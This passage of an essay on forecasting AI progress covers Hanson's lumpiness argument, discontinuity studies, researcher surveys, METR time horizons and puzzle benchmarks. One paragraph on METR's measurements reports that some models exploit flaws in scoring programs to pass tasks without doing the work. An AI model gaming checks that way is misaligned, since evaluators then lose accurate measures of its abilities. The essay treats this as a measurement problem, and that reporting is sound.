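Hanson expects much steadier progress between such transitions because he thinks innovation consists mostly of small steps. His examples include locomotives, whose speed and efficiency improved fairly smoothly. The biggest jumps made up a small share of the total improvement. Large ideas also need many small ones before they are useful, which spreads out their effects.

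His most specific evidence, in the blog post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, is about citations. In every field, most papers get few citations and some get a great many, but the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. A study in *Science* found that the distribution has nearly the same shape in most fields, once one divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. If AI research depended unusually heavily on a few breakthroughs, Hanson would expect its citations to be more concentrated than those of other fields.

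He offered this test in response to Yudkowsky, who thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence of sudden progress in AI. The program used no human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson answered that one large earthquake should not much change estimates of how common they are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Citations are a weak measure of progress, though. Hanson later added that the number of citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, so that the best paper in a slow year would get as many as a revolutionary one, and all fields would look alike however lumpy their progress. He considered this unlikely and suggested looking at the value of patents. One of his readers raised a different problem, that gradual research can produce a sudden result, and gave the atomic bomb as an example. Many small improvements went into the bomb. Each by itself added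 nothing to the size of the explosion, but together they took it from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, looked directly for sudden jumps. The researchers measured each jump by how many years earlier it came than the past trend predicted. For example, if a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, was gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. They counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged by eye that it was a clear break from the earlier trend.

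| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps, since one event can affect several trends. On average, these jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

The sample exaggerates how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of sudden progress, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12, and gave a rough guess that four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, while noting that even four might be too many. Four out of 50 is 8 percent, compared with 32 percent of AI Impacts' trends.

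*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, and several of them show how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. Aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When two pilots did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone following both trends could have predicted the jump. AI could produce similar jumps wherever a system is useless until it can finish a whole job.

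Other jumps mattered less than they appear to. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one assumes that ship sizes were already growing faster than exponentially. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

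The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Forecasts of machine intelligence should probably give more weight to the second group, because a machine that replaces a skilled worker has to do many things well at once.

The investigation included two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was also less than ten years ahead of its trend, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

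These findings mostly support Hanson. Even in a sample chosen for its jumps, about 86 percent of progress happened outside them. However, Grace noticed that the rate of progress had changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct, or carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward.

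A change in the rate can affect a forecast much more than the jump itself. Suppose that machine intelligence is ten doublings away and each takes six years, which puts it 60 years off. A breakthrough worth two doublings brings the date forward by 12 years. If the remaining eight doublings then take three years each, the wait falls to 24 years. Grace calls the connection between jumps and new rates a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a forecaster should recalculate the rate after a large jump as well as move the starting point.

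### Why lumpiness widens a forecast

Even when a forecast gets the average rate of progress right, the actual date may be further from the forecast if progress is lumpy. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson supposed that human-level AI was 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, including next year. If it depends on a great many small steps, delays on some will largely offset quick progress on others, and the wait will be within about 10 percent of 200 years.

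A simple model gives the cases in between. Let the goal require n equal steps that arrive at random, with an average wait of 200/n years for each. The average total is always 200 years, but the typical deviation from it (the standard deviation) depends on n:

> standard deviation = 200 / √n years

| Steps required | Standard deviation | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 200 years |
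|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 4 | 100 years | under 0.1% | 14% | 57% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero | practically zero | 51% |

With a hundred steps, the standard deviation is 10 percent of the average, as in Hanson's example. With one step, there is almost a 10 percent chance of success within 20 years and a 14 percent chance of no success after 400. Lumpy progress therefore makes both very early and very late dates more likely. Anyone who thinks AI needs only one or two more big ideas should give a wide range of dates, and has reason to prepare for an early one even if the average is far off.

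A forecaster can use smooth progress to narrow the range of likely finish dates only with the kind of rough estimate of the remaining work that Hanson asked for. If a field took decades to get halfway, it is unlikely to finish in the next five years. But a forecaster who does not know whether the field is halfway or nearly done cannot rule out its finishing that soon.

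## What experts say about how far the field has come

People who have spent their careers in AI might know how close the field is to its goal, even if no chart can show it. In a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson proposed asking researchers with at least twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

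Hanson had worked in AI until 1993. He estimated progress in the areas he knew best, those related to probability, at 5 to 10 percent and had noticed no acceleration. The most impressive demonstration he saw at a conference that summer was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated about 27 percent of its sentences true, which he considered good for such a hard problem.

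Dividing the twenty years by the fraction gives the total time, as in the linear formula:

| Distance covered in 20 years | Total time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 years | 80 years |
| 10% | 200 years | 180 years |
| 5% | 400 years | 380 years |
| 1% | 2,000 years | 1,980 years |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. But the estimate is very sensitive to small differences when the reported progress is small. If one researcher says their field has come 1 percent of the way in 20 years and another says 5 percent, they agree that it has barely started, but their answers imply dates 1,600 years apart.

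### Fifteen researchers

Over the next five years, Hanson put his questions to about fifteen researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan said 10 percent for knowledge representation. Aaron Dollar said less than 1 percent for robotic grasping, although he had seen progress speed up. Boi Faltings said that in constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, computers had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

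The sample is tiny, and Hanson did not choose it systematically. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) adds that Hanson asked them in conversation and that their answers agree with his own, so he may have inspired some of the agreement.

His answers also conflict with what researchers said when asked for a date. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from about the same time, in which the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040.

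Hanson thinks the dates are the less reliable answers. In his interview with AI Impacts, he argued that people thinking about something distant and abstract rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, someone may be sure of having a happy marriage one day but much less sure how next week will go with a particular partner. A researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years is well aware of what still doesn't work.

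That is a reasonable argument for asking about particular subfields, but later progress in one of his subfields allows a test of the estimates. In 2013 Claire Cardie told him that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way to human level in twenty years. At that rate, it would need another 80 years. Henry Kautz's answer in 2016 was 10 percent, which implies another 180 years, though he had noticed acceleration in the previous five. Within about ten years of Cardie's answer, language models were answering questions and summarizing documents for millions of people. It is debatable whether they have reached human level at everything her field studied, but hardly anybody would now say the field has most of a century to go.

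### Why newcomers give shorter estimates

AI Impacts asked much the same question in a larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016. Respondents named their subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the letters stand for human-level AI) extrapolates from both sets of answers:

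| Respondents | Number | Median wait, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 years |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |

Experience therefore seems to explain part of the difference between the surveys, although eight veterans are too few to estimate how much. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Most of the progress may also have been recent, in which case veterans average it with many slower years.

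The second explanation can produce a large gap even if everyone judges past progress correctly. Suppose that the distance a field has covered doubles every five years and now stands at 20 percent. Someone who joined five years ago, when it stood at 10 percent, has seen the field cover 11 percent of the distance that remained then. At that rate, the rest would take another 40 years. Someone who joined twenty years ago, when it stood at 1.25 percent, has seen the field cover 19 percent of the distance that remained then, which implies another 85 years. If the doubling continues, the field will need only 12 more years, so the more experienced researcher's forecast is the worse of the two.

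Two-thirds of the respondents in 2016 said progress in their subfield was accelerating. This is decent evidence against projecting a constant yearly fraction, because people who work in a field every day are well placed to notice acceleration. But only four of the nine people who answered Hanson's question about the pace said the same. Grace suggests some researchers may think of steady exponential growth as a constant pace. If so, an answer of "no acceleration" is compatible with the doubling in the example.

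The fraction is much harder to judge than the change of pace, because it depends on work that nobody has done yet. One sign of this difficulty is an inconsistency in the 2016 answers. Respondents who described machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while those who described a narrow subfield implied 44. The wait for the whole field should be at least as long as the wait for any subfield, because every subfield should have reached human level by the time the whole field does.

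### A thousandfold every twenty years

There is a more serious objection to the longest estimates. During the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents were judging, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. A forecast that progress will continue at that rate for 372 years assumes that computing power will keep growing too:

> 1000^(372/20) ≈ 10⁵⁶

A more careful calculation separates price from spending. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, the same money will buy about 10⁴⁸ times as much computation after 372 years. If the world economy grows by 3.5 percent a year and spending on the largest projects grows with it, their budgets will be about 10⁵ times as large. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, so the largest training run by then would take about 10⁷⁶.

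For comparison, Erdil uses the physical limits on computation to estimate that all of evolution performed fewer than 10⁴⁵ useful operations. Evolution produced human intelligence through an undirected search, so it is very hard to believe that engineers will need 10³¹ times as much computation to do the same.

By the same method, the 142-year estimate from the veterans of 2016 implies about 10⁴³ operations, which is extremely high but no longer absurd. The 36-year estimate implies about 10²⁸, so the objection hardly affects it.

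One could keep Hanson's steady pace by assuming that progress follows the logarithm of computing power, so that each tenfold increase covers the same distance. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, which gives:

> tenfold increases needed in total = 3 / fraction covered in 20 years

An estimate of 5 percent then implies sixty tenfold increases, and an estimate of 10 percent implies thirty. Anyone who thinks fifteen would be enough has to put the progress of those twenty years at 20 percent. This check is useful because it turns a vague impression of distance into a number to compare with brains and evolution.

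On this logarithmic measure, the date also depends on how fast computing power grows. For several years in the 2010s, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, fast enough to produce in three years the progress that had earlier taken twenty. Developers achieved much of that growth by spending more, and nobody can keep increasing spending that fast for decades.

The fractions people report could also rise slowly at first and then quickly, as the transcribed share of the genome did in Kurzweil's example. Most people would probably judge a machine as clever as a chimpanzee to be much less than 90 percent of the way to a human. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of the history of life had passed, and human brains are only a few times larger than theirs.

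Hanson explains that last step differently. He told AI Impacts that human minds are not very different from chimpanzee minds, and that modest improvements let people copy one another well enough for culture to accumulate. But if modest improvements can matter that much once a species crosses a threshold, it is even harder to judge from visible abilities how far AI still has to go.

A defender of the long estimates can reply that computing power isn't what limits AI progress, and that perhaps nobody would know how to build a human-level system even with unlimited computation. In that case, computing power would only have grown alongside the progress, and extrapolating its growth over 372 years wouldn't show what the goal requires. This reply is logically sound, but it doesn't fit very well with Sutton's history or the success of language models, which both suggest that extra computation has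 been a main source of progress. Hanson can't easily use it either, since he has suggested that better hardware leads to better algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas.

### Judging the future by what works now

Erdil cites Hanson's survey as an example of extrapolating from current capabilities. He accepts that this is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But he objects that, for tasks AI can't do at all, forecasters tend to imagine a better version of whatever exists at the time.

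In 2016, Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and couldn't do. The table includes none of the abilities that had become most prominent by 2025: question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. A few years earlier, Frey and Osborne had written in an influential economics paper that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer writing procedures for every contingency, but training made that restriction obsolete.

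This criticism also applies to a safeguard in Hanson's survey. He asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone can redefine a field in hindsight to fit its successes. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves out abilities that fell outside the old definitions. It also assumes that each subfield advances separately, whereas one method, training large neural networks, advanced many of them at once.

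Erdil instead starts from the computation needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumes that this amount lies somewhere between what developers have already used and his 10⁴⁵ limit for evolution, with every tenfold step equally likely. He expects the cumulative computation used by developers to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which gives roughly a 20 percent chance of finding such algorithms by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks more training could make up for worse algorithms, which would raise the chance again. His assumptions are explicit, but treating every tenfold step as equally likely is a guess about the remaining distance, so he has the same problem as Hanson's respondents.

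### Every task or every job

Hanson noticed that the dates researchers give depend on how one asks. AI Impacts has asked some people when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to take over every occupation. If machines can do every task, one would expect them to be able to do every job. The surveys give these dates for a 50 percent chance:

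| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. The forecast date differs by more than half a century depending on whether the question is about whole occupations or tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. People who think about a whole occupation may picture laws, customers and physical work that they forget when they think about tasks.

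Researchers' forecasts have also changed a lot over time. In 2016 they expected AI to be able to do every task by 2061, 45 years away. By 2024 that would have left 37 years, but researchers then said 18. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts notes that some of this change could be due to a different sample, since the 2023 survey covered six leading conferences and journals and the previous one only two. The latest survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, and it probably underrepresented the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

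Researchers disagree about how far the field still has to go, even when they answer the same questions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a small poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews conducted in October 2026. The poll defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said AGI already existed, while 52 percent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

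### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

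Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The definition is also demanding, because the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Some of the panel's questions also ask panelists to predict what the panel itself will say. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute corrected a report that had presented one such answer as an ordinary probability. The average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. Someone certain that rapid progress would not happen could still give that answer if they expected 23 percent of the panel to disagree.

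In a separate 2026 report on AI research, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The panel's forecasts of time horizons show how this could happen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that in April 2026 they could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent reliability. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months, but not to reach eight hours until 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so each would have to take two and a half to three years.

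At the pace the experts forecast for 2026, systems would reach eight hours around September 2027, although medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other and some panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. The superforecasters nearly matched the experts' figure for the end of 2026 but expected eight hours by 2028. The public expected about three hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2037.

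## Tests of AI systems on longer and more complex tasks

METR's time horizons, which the forecasting panel was trying to predict, give a past rate of progress for AI itself. How far we can rely on that rate depends on how METR calculates it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The method goes like this:

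1. Skilled people attempt each task. Its length is the average time of those who succeed.
2. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success for each task length on a logarithmic scale.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as:

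> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)

Here β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

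METR chose length as its measure because AI systems seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's blog post on the paper.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Most of the horizons below are from the enlarged suite's results that month or later:

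| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Individual values are less certain than the table suggests. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, so changing the tasks raised it by more than half. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours before the correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's corrected value with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a range of nearly two doublings.

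The doubling time depends mainly on which years the fit includes:

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | 2019 onwards | 207 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 onwards | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days |

Later estimates of the doubling time mostly fall between the last two rows. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's later results, gives 129 days since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

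Errors in the human times appear to have little effect on these rates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all horizons equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better people. If it did, those tasks are longer than their recorded times suggest, and the slope would change too.

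The horizon could also be growing faster than exponentially. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. A reader called this strong evidence against AI 2027's faster-than-exponential forecast of four hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold that year. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours, by Ramez Naam's reading of METR's chart. That was a few months later than forecast, but much closer to the forecast than the reader had expected. It also exceeded the 3.4 hours that the panel's median expert predicted for the end of 2026. However, one model's result near the forecast isn't enough to establish that growth is faster than exponential.

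Mythos Preview also exceeded the range that the test can measure reliably. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that length. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on abilities relevant to AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at work requiring judgment.

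### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the exponential formula gives:

> log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

| Doubling time | Wait | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 26 months | April 2028 |
| 6 years | 23 years | late 2048 |

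Kwa and colleagues projected that AI systems would reach a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Even at their slower rate, the projected date is now earlier, because the newest models are above the old trend line.

The last row uses Kurzweil's estimate for software productivity, which differs from time horizon. A good engineer could complete a month-long project in 1975 and still can, so people's time horizons have hardly changed, even though a month's work now produces much more. The table therefore doesn't show that AI progress has exceeded the past rate by a factor of 18 or more.

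AI's horizon can also double several times without much effect on productivity. Suppose that all of a company's work consists of eight-hour jobs that nobody can divide. Doubling the horizon twice, from five minutes to twenty, would save the company almost nothing, while doubling it twice from four hours to sixteen would change the business.

A 50 percent chance of success is also too low for most engineering. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long. Under the logistic formula, a fivefold gap means that β is about 0.86, from which one can work out horizons at other success rates:

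| Success rate | Horizon of a 12-hour model | Wait for a 167-hour horizon, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 15 months |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 24 months |
| 90% | 56 minutes | 30 months |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 46 months |

The bottom row is speculative because it relies on a part of the curve that nobody has measured well. METR explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the table shows how much a forecast depends on the reliability a job requires. If a system works only when ten jobs are all done correctly, a machine that gets each one right 80 percent of the time produces a working system about one time in nine. At 99 percent, it succeeds nine times in ten. Checking and repairing the work improves those odds if somebody can tell which job went wrong.

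### A second trend

Time horizons come from one organization and one set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It fits a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark to these results, so models can be compared on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The best score on Epoch's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. The rate has been fairly steady since then. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских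 задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's latest estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

The index agrees surprisingly well with the time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon:

> 8 points a year → a doubling every 7½ months
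>
> 15 points a year → a doubling every 4 months

These are close to METR's older and newer rates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule was fitted to models that METR had tested. But the index makes it unlikely that the faster growth came only from METR's choice of tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train AI by rewarding correct results. Epoch found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The acceleration in 2024 may therefore be limited to work that can be checked automatically.

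Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again. METR had access to the company's internal data for eleven weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and METR's 95 percent interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam attributes much of the company's public gain to catching up with its rivals, and Epoch's index for the whole frontier does not show the pace nearly doubling.

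Comparing rates on an index has a more basic problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, argues that a steady trend means little unless each point on the scale represents the same amount of improvement. Nobody has shown this for any measure of AI capability. Stretching the upper part of Epoch's scale could turn its straight line into an accelerating curve without changing any test results.

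Task length in hours has a meaning outside the test, but equal proportional increases in it aren't equally difficult for an AI system either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

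This could have made some of the progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. It is unlikely to explain the speed of progress since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the easy stretch by February 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months from recent models, including from a fit to 2025 models alone.

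### Is a longer task a more complex one?

METR defines a task so that its length roughly reflects its complexity. A task must be one coherent piece of work that cannot easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a system in which each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such a task is difficult largely because its parts depend on one another.

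However, the tasks leave out much of what makes a real project complex. METR gives people and AI systems the same written instructions, so both start with about as much background as a new contractor. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make some real repairs to METR's own software. A month of a maintainer's work may therefore correspond to a test task of 5 to 18 months. AI systems would need 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings to reach that length than to reach one month, which would add 9 to 17 months if each doubling takes four months.

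Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. A constant gap in performance makes the forecast date for a given ability later but doesn't change the doubling time. But the tasks covered only a modest range of messiness, because a program could score even the messiest one.

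In later research, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its staff rate the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Ratings like these are hard to turn into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

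Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result when testing six models on office tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code, succeeded at research tasks that OpenAI employees gave them. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these two groups gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, only a little slower than on the test suite. Two groups of tasks are little data for fitting a curve, and employees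 may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved.

Naam reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion by looking at the horizon for 80 percent success. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the test trend suggests, and says OpenAI's grew far more slowly than forecast. Both results can be right. The curve for October is flatter than the one for March, so the agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A company can use such an agent to attempt ambitious work that somebody will check, but it still can't let the agent do routine work unsupervised.

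Cheating also makes recent time horizons less certain. Some models exploit flaws in the scoring program to pass a task without doing the work, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand and decide how to score them. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, completes five without cheating, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50 percent if the reviewers count cheating as failure, 71 percent if they exclude those runs, and 80 percent if they count them as successes. METR's June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice, and METR did not consider them robust.

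### Making one puzzle harder

Long tasks differ from short ones in many ways besides complexity. Researchers at Apple tried to isolate complexity by using puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models and ordinary language models on four of them. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution:

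> moves = 2^(number of disks) − 1

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain level of difficulty, both kinds solved almost none of the puzzles. Near that level, the reasoning models began to produce less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

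Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the AI model Claude Opus as first author. It pointed out that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limit. Apple had also included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. When asked for a short program to print the moves, models could handle a tower of 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen later said his reply had started as a joke and contained errors, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct.

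The output limit can't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves. At about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per move, the solution would use about a sixth of the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiments and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they worked through the puzzle in stages. However, they could solve river crossings with more than a hundred pairs of travellers when a solution existed.

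Even a sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that a model has hit a limit on complexity. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time and that one mistake ruins the solution:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |

The model is equally good at every move, yet it goes from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding over six disks. This calculation accounts for much of the shape of the collapse, but it doesn't explain why the models began to think less.

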